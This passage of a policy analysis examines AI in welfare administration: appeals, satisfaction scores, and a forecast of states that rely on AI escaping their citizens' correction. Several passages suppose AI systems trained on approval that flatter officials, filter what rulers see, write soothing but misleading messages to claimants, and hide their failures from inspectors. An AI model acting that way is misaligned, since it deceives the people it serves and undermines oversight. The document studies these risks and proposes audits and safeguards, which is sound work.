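Of those who read about the algorithm, 61% both thought the process unfair and said they would probably complain or appeal, compared with 33% of those who read about the human. On this evidence, AI makes people more willing to challenge a decision, at least when they know AI was involved and can see the decision was wrong.

Experience with algorithms may make people more suspicious of them. Everyone read two scenarios, the first about a job application. Among those who then read about the benefits algorithm, 74% thought its use unfair when an algorithm had also made the hiring decision in the first scenario, compared with 65% when a human had. This partly supports the last step of failure by success. But both scenarios ended badly for the applicant, so the survey cannot show whether several good experiences would have made people more trusting.

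People's stated intentions are a poor guide to how many will appeal. At least 11% of those who objected to the benefits algorithm said they were likely to appeal and also likely to take no action. The respondents also knew that the refusal was a mistake, whereas people facing real decisions, like the Australians who received Robodebt notices, often cannot be sure. This is a reason to expect fewer appeals in real life.

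Some evidence on actual appeals comes from social media. *Designing for Contestation* (2021) describes a survey by Myers West of users who had lost content to moderation. Of those who answered, 230 had appealed and 245 had not. Some did not know how to appeal, and others did not expect a response. Benefit claimants usually have more to lose, such as a month's rent, so they have more reason to appeal, but they may also find the forms harder and fear annoying the benefits office.

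A registered Italian experiment, *Algorithmic Inequality, Contestability, and Policy Support* (Pignataro, 2026), comes closer to measuring behaviour because participants would have to give up something to appeal. Pignataro planned to recruit about 12,000 adults and have an imaginary automated system grant or refuse each of them a voucher at random. Participants could then spend tickets for a real lottery on an explanation or an appeal. The number of tickets required would vary, and participants would know their chance of winning. The registry entry from January 2026 contains the design but no results.

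Pignataro predicts that offering appeals will protect support for the system but may widen inequality if appealing is harder for some people than for others. If so, a government could gain approval by announcing a right of appeal that mainly better-off citizens used. The experiment could test part of this, though giving up a lottery ticket to appeal is much easier than gathering old payslips before a deadline.

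### People who depend on the service

Most people who answer a survey about welfare are not claimants. In *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants*, Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan surveyed 3,249 people in the United States and Britain about AI systems that decide benefits faster but make more mistakes. The public as a whole generally accepted a modest loss of accuracy in return for speed, but claimants were less willing to accept AI in the welfare system.

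An average can hide disagreement between claimants and everyone else. If claimants are 10% of the population, and 30% of them support an automated system compared with 60% of everyone else, overall support is 57%. A minister could then truthfully announce that most people approve of the system, even though most claimants, who would have to live with its mistakes, do not.

The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* reports that non-claimants also misjudged what claimants wanted, even when given incentives to answer accurately. In the same research, telling people they could appeal to a human administrator slightly increased their trust but barely changed their opinion of using AI. The appeal was hypothetical, so people may have doubted that it would work. Claimants may know from experience that a formal right to appeal can be hard to use.

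### Reasons, reassurance and evidence

An agency can make automated decisions seem fairer by explaining them. Henning and Langenbach (2024) tested this with 4,250 participants and three kinds of public decision. People saw both human and automated decisions as fairer when they came with reasons. They saw automated decisions as less fair than human ones, but sufficiently individualized reasons largely removed that difference.

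*Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of public attitudes, describes a Belgian experiment by Kleizen and colleagues in which general information about ethical AI had little effect on trust or support for a policy. People's existing views about privacy, AI and government mattered more. The British texts had much larger effects, probably because they described specific failures instead of general principles.

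A good explanation can help someone appeal a decision by showing which fact the office got wrong. But people can also find an explanation convincing without being able to check it. In *Beyond Explanation*, Stewart (2026) gives the example of a loan applicant who learns that her credit history is too short but cannot see the data behind that judgement or compare her treatment with other people's.

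Stewart examined 168 real legal challenges to algorithmic decisions, including some about government benefits. Among the cases that had ended, challengers succeeded in 101 of 109 (93%) when they had obtained at least some evidence about how the system behaved, and in 1 of 11 when they had not.

This gap probably exaggerates how much access to evidence would help. Strong cases attract better lawyers, who are more likely to obtain evidence. Stewart also classified all the cases alone, and counted challengers as having partial access if they could make specific, testable claims about the system, which is easier for people with strong cases. The 9% success rate is also very uncertain because the second group had only 11 completed cases. Still, people plausibly need evidence to win, and a survey about whether an explanation felt fair would not measure whether they could get it.

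### Testing AI in working offices

Standard questionnaires can miss concerns that people raise in interviews. In *Balancing Automation and Discretion* (2026), 43 people used a self-service kiosk to renew an identity card and apply for social housing. They dealt with AI alone, AI under human supervision, or a human advised by AI. Ratings did not differ significantly among the three groups, but in interviews people asked for help with appeals and for human oversight that was more than symbolic. With so few people in each group, the ratings could have missed all but large differences.

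Governments can run larger experiments in their own offices. Ferreira and Cermeño León (2026), in *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity*, randomly assigned analysts at Peru's environmental enforcement agency to receive their cases from a manager or an algorithm. The algorithm reduced the share of cases finished on time by five percentage points. This experiment measured officials' work rather than citizens' opinions, but it shows that an agency can randomise its use of an algorithm. Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, also used a randomised trial and argue that researchers need to evaluate legal AI where people will use it.

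A field experiment on contestability would have to count both wrong decisions and successful appeals. Suppose a benefits office with human staff wrongly refuses 200 people a year, and 50 of them win on appeal. After the office introduces AI, it wrongly refuses 100 people a year, and 10 of them win on appeal. The number left with a wrong refusal falls from 150 to 90, so the AI has made the service better. But a wrongly refused applicant now has a 10% chance of getting the decision changed, down from 25%.

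Satisfaction would probably rise in this example, and a vignette study could not reveal either change. A government could measure both by introducing AI to offices in a random order, asking outside inspectors to check a sample of refusals, and recording who appealed and who won.

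## Whether a state could please its citizens and escape their correction

A benefits office that makes appeals harder must still answer to ministers, judges and voters. Some researchers fear that a whole state could stop answering to its citizens even as its services improved and its satisfaction scores rose. No state has yet used AI to do this, so their fear rests on an argument about why governments serve people.

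### The forecast in six premises

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that governments treat people fairly well because they depend on them. As AI takes over human work, people could lose their influence even if no AI system tried to seize power. Niu adds that rulers might not notice, because whoever sorts their information decides what they know. Together with the evidence on satisfaction scores, these arguments give a forecast with six premises.

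| | Premise | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | States have served citizens partly because they needed their taxes, labour and compliance. | Historical evidence, with disputed causes |
| 2 | AI will greatly reduce that need. | Forecast without direct evidence |
| 3 | A government that needs its citizens less will leave them less power to correct it. | Forecast, with indirect evidence from oil states |
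| 4 | It will still want calm and approval. | Evidence from unelected governments that still need their citizens |
| 5 | It can get both without giving up power. | Evidence from particular services, but none from a state run largely by AI |
| 6 | The systems that inform officials will hide many failures from them. | Forecast, with weak statistical evidence |

The forecast depends on the first five premises, while the sixth would make the loss of power harder to notice. Someone who gives each of the five an 80% chance of being true, assuming the ones before it are true, should give all five together a chance of about 33% (0.8⁵). That would still be a serious risk, especially since Kulveit and colleagues think people might never regain their influence.

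### Why states have served their citizens

Governments have needed people to work, pay taxes and serve as soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues follow the sociologist Charles Tilly in arguing that this need pushed states to educate people and extend their political rights. Even dictators needed people to staff the police, and they had to worry about coups and uprisings.

The history is less settled than this suggests. *Democracy isn't ready for the AI revolution*, a forum essay that shares the worry, concedes that no single accepted theory explains what caused democracy. Kulveit and colleagues also cite Agustina Paglayan, who argues that governments often built schools after mass violence to teach obedience. If so, governments created some services because they wanted order, and a government could still want order after it stopped needing skilled workers.

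Pensioners are another difficulty, because they do little paid work and no fighting, yet many democracies spend heavily on them. They vote, and younger workers expect to draw pensions one day. The need for labour may therefore explain less about democracies than about states without real elections.

### How far AI could reduce the need

Taxes on work are the largest source of government revenue, according to Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*. They use a formula from the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood for the most a government can raise from such taxes, as a share of national income:

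(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

Here α is the share of income that goes to owners of capital, including AI systems, and ε measures how strongly taxable work shrinks as the tax rises. If ε is 0.5 and owners of capital receive 40% of income, the maximum is 0.6/1.3, or about 46%. If they receive 80%, the maximum falls to 0.2/1.1, or about 18%.

A government in that position would have to tax something else. It might struggle to tax AI companies, which can move their profits to low-tax countries, and it could then come to depend on those companies. Irwin and colleagues propose taxing AI use at the point of sale, partly to stop citizens losing influence. Such a tax would keep public services funded, but it would also give the state an income that did not depend on its citizens' work. They would tax only final consumers, so the state would at least need people who could afford to buy AI services.

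Using the money to support people who had lost their jobs could create another problem. Kulveit and colleagues point out that the state would gain economic leverage over these people when they no longer had any over the state. A family living on a state payment has more to fear from annoying the government than one living on wages.

Soldiers and police can refuse orders, which is harder to prevent than a tax shortfall. AI could reduce the number of people whose refusal matters, but people would still have to supply and maintain autonomous weapons, and they could refuse. *Democracy isn't ready for the AI revolution* cites a 2019 index in which at least 75 of 176 countries were using AI for surveillance. The claim that a government could stop protests before they began is a forecast, though many of the tools exist.

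### What oil states suggest

Some governments already get most of their money without taxing their citizens' work. Political scientists call them rentier states, and most depend on oil revenue. *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?* (Ross 2015), a review of the evidence, concludes that oil wealth helps authoritarian governments survive. An analysis of 246 estimates from 29 studies found that oil had a negative effect on democracy. Between 1960 and 2008, no country with more oil and gas income per person than Mexico successfully became democratic.

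Who receives the money seems to matter. From 1960 to 1979, dictatorships with oil were as likely to become democracies as those without it. After 1979, those without oil were almost three times as likely to do so. Ross attributes the change to the nationalisations of the 1970s, when governments took over profits that had gone to foreign companies. On this account, AI would free rulers from depending on taxpayers only if the rulers could get hold of its profits.

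Some studies find that oil makes existing democracies more stable, others find no such effect, and a few find that it helps rich democracies but endangers poor ones. But all seven within-country studies that Ross reviews found that windfalls helped elected local officials stay in office, though in one study of Brazilian towns the advantage lasted only one election.

The best evidence on how citizens react to the source of public money comes from a field experiment with 1,863 villagers in Indonesia. Treating villagers as taxpayers made them monitor officials more, while treating public money as a windfall did not. This suggests that people might watch a government less closely if AI profits funded it, even if they could still vote. But the experiment covered only one district and cannot show what would happen after decades without income tax.

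Sceptics, including the political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, found that changes in a country's oil wealth did not predict later changes in its democracy. Ross answers that long-term levels of oil income matter more than short-term changes, and that Haber and Menaldo's result disappears once the period after 1980 is analysed separately. He is judging a debate he has taken part in. In a later review, *The Politics of the Resource Curse*, Ross (2018) acknowledges considerable disagreement about how resources cause political harm. Oil may protect rulers by letting them cut taxes, but it may also pay for repression or give rulers more reason to hold on to office. AI wealth could do any of these, so the comparison with oil supports the forecast but doesn't show that the cause would be the state's reduced dependence on taxpayers.

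Irwin and colleagues say that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, which are rich countries. The mistake matters because a Saudi citizen can receive good public services from a government she cannot vote out, which is much closer to the forecast than widespread poverty would be.

### Elections and courts

A pensioner's vote counts as much as a surgeon's, and courts hear claimants regardless of how much tax they pay. Citizens might therefore keep their power after the state stopped needing their work. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal proposal for organising AI agents as companies, answers fears of disempowerment this way, arguing that people will still be able to vote, choose representatives and regulate AI.

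*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) calls such confidence a "democracy fallacy", arguing that democratic states have never held economic power to account. That claim is too sweeping, since elected governments have broken up monopolies and introduced minimum wages. But the reply in *How to Count AIs* assumes that votes will keep deciding who governs, which the forecast disputes.

A defeated president leaves office partly because officials would stop obeying a president who tried to stay, and soldiers might refuse to help. If software did most of their work, it might obey whoever controlled the passwords. Courts are similarly vulnerable because judges rely on other people to carry out their rulings. Robodebt continued for years after a tribunal had begun rejecting its debts. Kulveit and colleagues also describe a less visible change, in which elections continue but politicians rely on AI to tell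 them which laws to pass and what existing law means.

No one has observed either change in an AI-run state. The evidence on oil in democracies is mixed, which gives reason to doubt that losing a tax base would by itself end fair elections in a rich country with independent courts. The forecast is more plausible for governments that already cannot lose an election, because they have fewer safeguards to dismantle.

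### Whether such a state would bother to please anyone

A government that no longer needed its citizens might spend nothing on pleasing them. Kulveit and colleagues allow for this in what they call absolute disempowerment, where people struggle even to meet basic needs. Any honest satisfaction survey would show that hardship. In relative disempowerment, crime and petty corruption fall and services become more efficient, but citizens can no longer influence the state, and a satisfaction score would not reveal that loss of influence.

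Unelected governments today care what citizens think. China's leaders commission many opinion polls, according to ChinaFile, but leave many of the results unpublished. *Constituency Service Under Nondemocratic Rule* describes a test in which researchers sent more than 1,200 realistic appeals to Chinese local governments, which were about as responsive as similar services in democracies. Citizens can evidently receive good service without having the power to remove their rulers.

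*Sources of Authoritarian Responsiveness*, by Chen, Pan and Xu, examines why officials respond to citizens. The researchers posted requests to 2,103 Chinese county governments, and about a third replied. Wu, who wrote a guide to replicating the results, reports that counties were considerably more responsive when the writer threatened to take collective action or tell the county's superiors. Claiming to be a Communist Party member made no significant difference.

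Both threats work because the government still depends on people. Automated policing could make protests less dangerous to it. If software replaced local officials, the leadership would have fewer people to monitor and less use for citizens' reports about them. The forecast therefore holds only if the government can safely ignore its citizens' demands but still finds their anger inconvenient. It is unclear how long a government would stay in that position. The review *Responsive Authoritarianism in China* reports that recent studies seem to show responsiveness declining as the leadership centralises control, which fits the worry that good service lasts only while rulers want it.

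Cheap ways of winning approval might last longer than expensive ones. A government that cared only slightly about keeping its citizens calm would have little reason to build a hospital, but it could easily afford software that sent a sympathetic message to everyone on the waiting list. Experiments on chatbots trained to win approval suggest that software could learn to write such messages without being told to deceive anyone.

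Pleasing people is not always easy, though. Wei, Yao and Zhang, in *Authoritarian responsiveness and political attitudes during COVID-19*, showed people in China real posts from a government-backed scheme for requesting medical help. The posts did not improve people's ratings, perhaps because each one also showed someone who had not yet got help.

A government might also mistake calm for approval. Sixth Tone's *Chinese City Records, Analyzes Citizens’ Emotions* describes a hotline that classified 81,124 callers (about 88%) as "mild", 5,864 as "gloomy", 4,885 as "irritated" and 541 as "out of control". A supervisor took the large share of mild callers as a sign that residents were satisfied with the hotline, but some of those callers were probably just polite, or careful about how they spoke to an official.

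### What rulers would know

Niu illustrates the danger of intermediaries with three stories from Chinese history. At the end of the Qin dynasty, the chancellor Zhao Gao brought a deer to court and called it a horse. He later prosecuted the officials who had called it a deer, and the rest were too afraid to contradict him. Under the Tang, the eunuchs who carried the emperor's documents came to decide which ones he saw first, so news of a famine could reach him after he had approved a military campaign. Ming secretaries attached a draft reply to each document, and the emperor usually approved it because rejecting it meant working out an answer himself.

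Software could advise a minister, choose which files the minister sees, and draft the decision, all at once. If the advice comes from a model trained on approval, it may agree with the minister who consults it. The minister would keep the right to decide but might have little idea what had been left out.

The three stories show how this can happen, but not how often. Niu's statistical test covers ten rich democracies. A rise of 0.1 on a 0-to-1 index of online public services was associated with a fall of about 10 percentage points in the chance of any publicly recorded AI failure the following year. That estimate was only marginally significant, and a second version of the test relied on six countries. Once a country had recorded a failure, the index did not predict how many it recorded.

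Filtered information could also undermine the state the forecast describes. A ruler who wants calm needs to know when people are becoming angry, and if every system reports contentment, a revolt may come as a surprise. Rulers therefore have a selfish reason to keep at least one unfiltered survey, which may be why some governments run polls they never publish.

### Scores for people whom elections overlook

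Satisfaction data can give a neglected group more influence. Suppose 2% of a hospital's patients are deaf, and 40% of them are satisfied, compared with 85% of other patients. Overall satisfaction is 84%, so neither the average nor an election is likely to reveal the problem. A breakdown by group would, and a newspaper or an opposition party could use that breakdown to embarrass the hospital into hiring interpreters.

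That only works if the hospital publishes the breakdown and somebody is free to use it. A government could learn from a secret poll that deaf patients were unhappy, but the patients would have no way to make it act. Some groups are also too small or too frightened to show up in a survey. But the forecast is no reason to collect less data about them, and a government that stopped asking would leave them worse off.

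### Outside surveys and audits

Fairly good evidence supports independent surveys when they check facts. The English health regulator's survey found that far fewer patients had left emergency departments within four hours than hospitals claimed. But the government could still cut an independent survey's funding.

Audits have also uncovered false figures. Bevan and Hood describe nine English hospital trusts that improperly adjusted their waiting lists, affecting nearly 6,000 patient records. Four trusts found the problem themselves, but the other five cases were discovered only after pressure from outsiders. Bevan and Hood complain of an "audit hole", because inspectors examined hospitals constantly but checked the underlying data only occasionally. They recommend a body similar to the Office of Performance Data proposed by the public management scholar Robert Behn.

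Auditing AI would require a record of what the system left out. Niu proposes that a welfare system log which evidence it used, which it found but excluded, and why. An inspector could then check whether the system routinely dropped payslips that supported claimants. Niu also wants a safety team that is separate from the people improving the score and can block a release, with a record of each time it did so. These proposals address the right problem, but Niu does not report a trial of either.

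### Measures that managers cannot predict

Hospitals that knew when the government would measure emergency waits could bring in extra staff for that week. Bevan and Hood suggest making the details of measurement less predictable. Drivers may know where a speed camera is, but not whether it is working or what speed will trigger it. A government could likewise publish its general standards in advance, choose the exact measures and dates at random, and explain its choices afterwards.

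Bevan and Hood use the case of Harold Shipman, an English family doctor who murdered at least 215 patients, to show what predictable monitoring can miss. A statistical check of deaths in his practice would have identified him in 1988, but they think he would have kept his killings below the check's threshold if he had known it.

They also recommend in-person visits. Nursing home inspectors in the United States and Australia almost always get a useful tip from staff during a visit. This is a reason to keep some human staff in automated services, since software that has learned to mislead claimants will probably not report this to an inspector.

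Bevan and Hood do not expect random measurement to end gaming. They argue from Soviet history and general reasoning, not from a trial comparing random with predictable measurement. Randomness works only against tricks that depend on timing. A soothing message that raises ratings every day will also raise them on a randomly chosen survey day.

### Pay and letters tuned for approval

Taking satisfaction scores out of pay and rankings removes one reason to manipulate them. The evidence that this improves services is weaker, because Scottish hospital staff rarely used comparisons that had no consequences. A reasonable compromise is to use satisfaction scores to find faults and tie any rewards to audited records, such as claimants' waiting times.

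A government could also forbid agencies from choosing letters by how much they please people. Suppose an office tests two refusal letters. Claimants rate the first 4.2 out of 5 and the second 3.9, but among every 100 people whom the office wrongly refused, 12 appeal after reading the first and 20 after reading the second. Under the rule, the office could still run such tests, but it would have to judge the letters by whether people understood them and appealed when they had good reason to, and keep the results for inspectors.

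Nobody has shown that such a limit would work. Kulveit and colleagues expect restrictions on AI to be mostly stopgaps, because the more value a rule sacrifices, the stronger the incentive to get round it. This rule would be easier to defend because it would sacrifice little except approval. But an agency could still justify sending the most soothing version of a letter by claiming it was also the clearest.

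### Counting appeals and corrections

Agencies could publish how many refused applicants appeal, how many appeals succeed, and how long people wait to get what they were owed. These figures are directly relevant to contestability, but they are as ambiguous as complaint counts. A high reversal rate may mean that the agency makes many mistakes or that its appeals work well.

Suppose a benefits office wrongly refuses 200 people a year, 100 people appeal, and 50 of them win after an average wait of 120 days. The office could make its figures look better in two opposite ways.

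| What the office does | Wrong refusals | Appeals decided | Reversal rate | Average days to correction | People left with a wrong refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 200 | 100 | 50% | 120 | 150 |
| Pays 40 strong cases just before their hearings | 200 | 60 | 17% | 120 | 150 |
| Refuses 100 more eligible people, then pays them a day after they appeal | 300 | 200 | 75% | 41 | 150 |

Paying the 40 strong cases makes the office look more accurate. Those claimants get their money, but the tribunal never rules on their cases, so there is no ruling that could help anyone else. Refusing 100 more eligible people and then reversing those refusals would raise the share of wrong refusals that the office corrected from 25% to 50%. This makes the office look quick to correct itself, although it has only reversed easy mistakes that it created.

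The number of people left with a wrong refusal stays at 150, so it is the best of these figures to publish. The office cannot calculate it from appeals alone. Outside inspectors would have to examine a random sample of all refusals, including unchallenged ones. Even then, the office could lower the number by talking people out of applying or by leaving evidence out of their files. It could also shorten the reported time to correction by measuring from the appeal instead of the mistake, or by averaging only finished cases. Publishing the age of unfinished cases would expose the second method.

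### Measuring whether citizens can still correct the state

A tribunal can repay every claimant even if no one can change the rule that caused the mistakes. A measure of correctability would therefore have to track what happens after a government loses a case. One possible measure is how long a policy continues after a court rules against it, and how many people it affects in that time. Governments could game this too, by settling cases before a ruling or replacing an unlawful rule with a nearly identical one.

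Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking how complex laws have become, how large a part AI plays in courts, policy and security forces, and how well democratic procedures still influence outcomes. *Democracy isn't ready for the AI revolution* discusses how many people must cooperate before a government can use force. A fall in that number would be a warning even if satisfaction were rising. None of these measures has a known danger level, and a government might keep figures about its security forces secret.

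Any of these safeguards would be easier to adopt while governments still depend on taxpayers and fear losing elections. Kulveit and colleagues expect countries that limit AI to fall behind those that do not, so governments might hesitate even then. A government that did act would also need to protect the survey body, the inspectors and the right of appeal, for example in a constitution, so that a later government that needed its citizens less could not abolish them by an ordinary vote.
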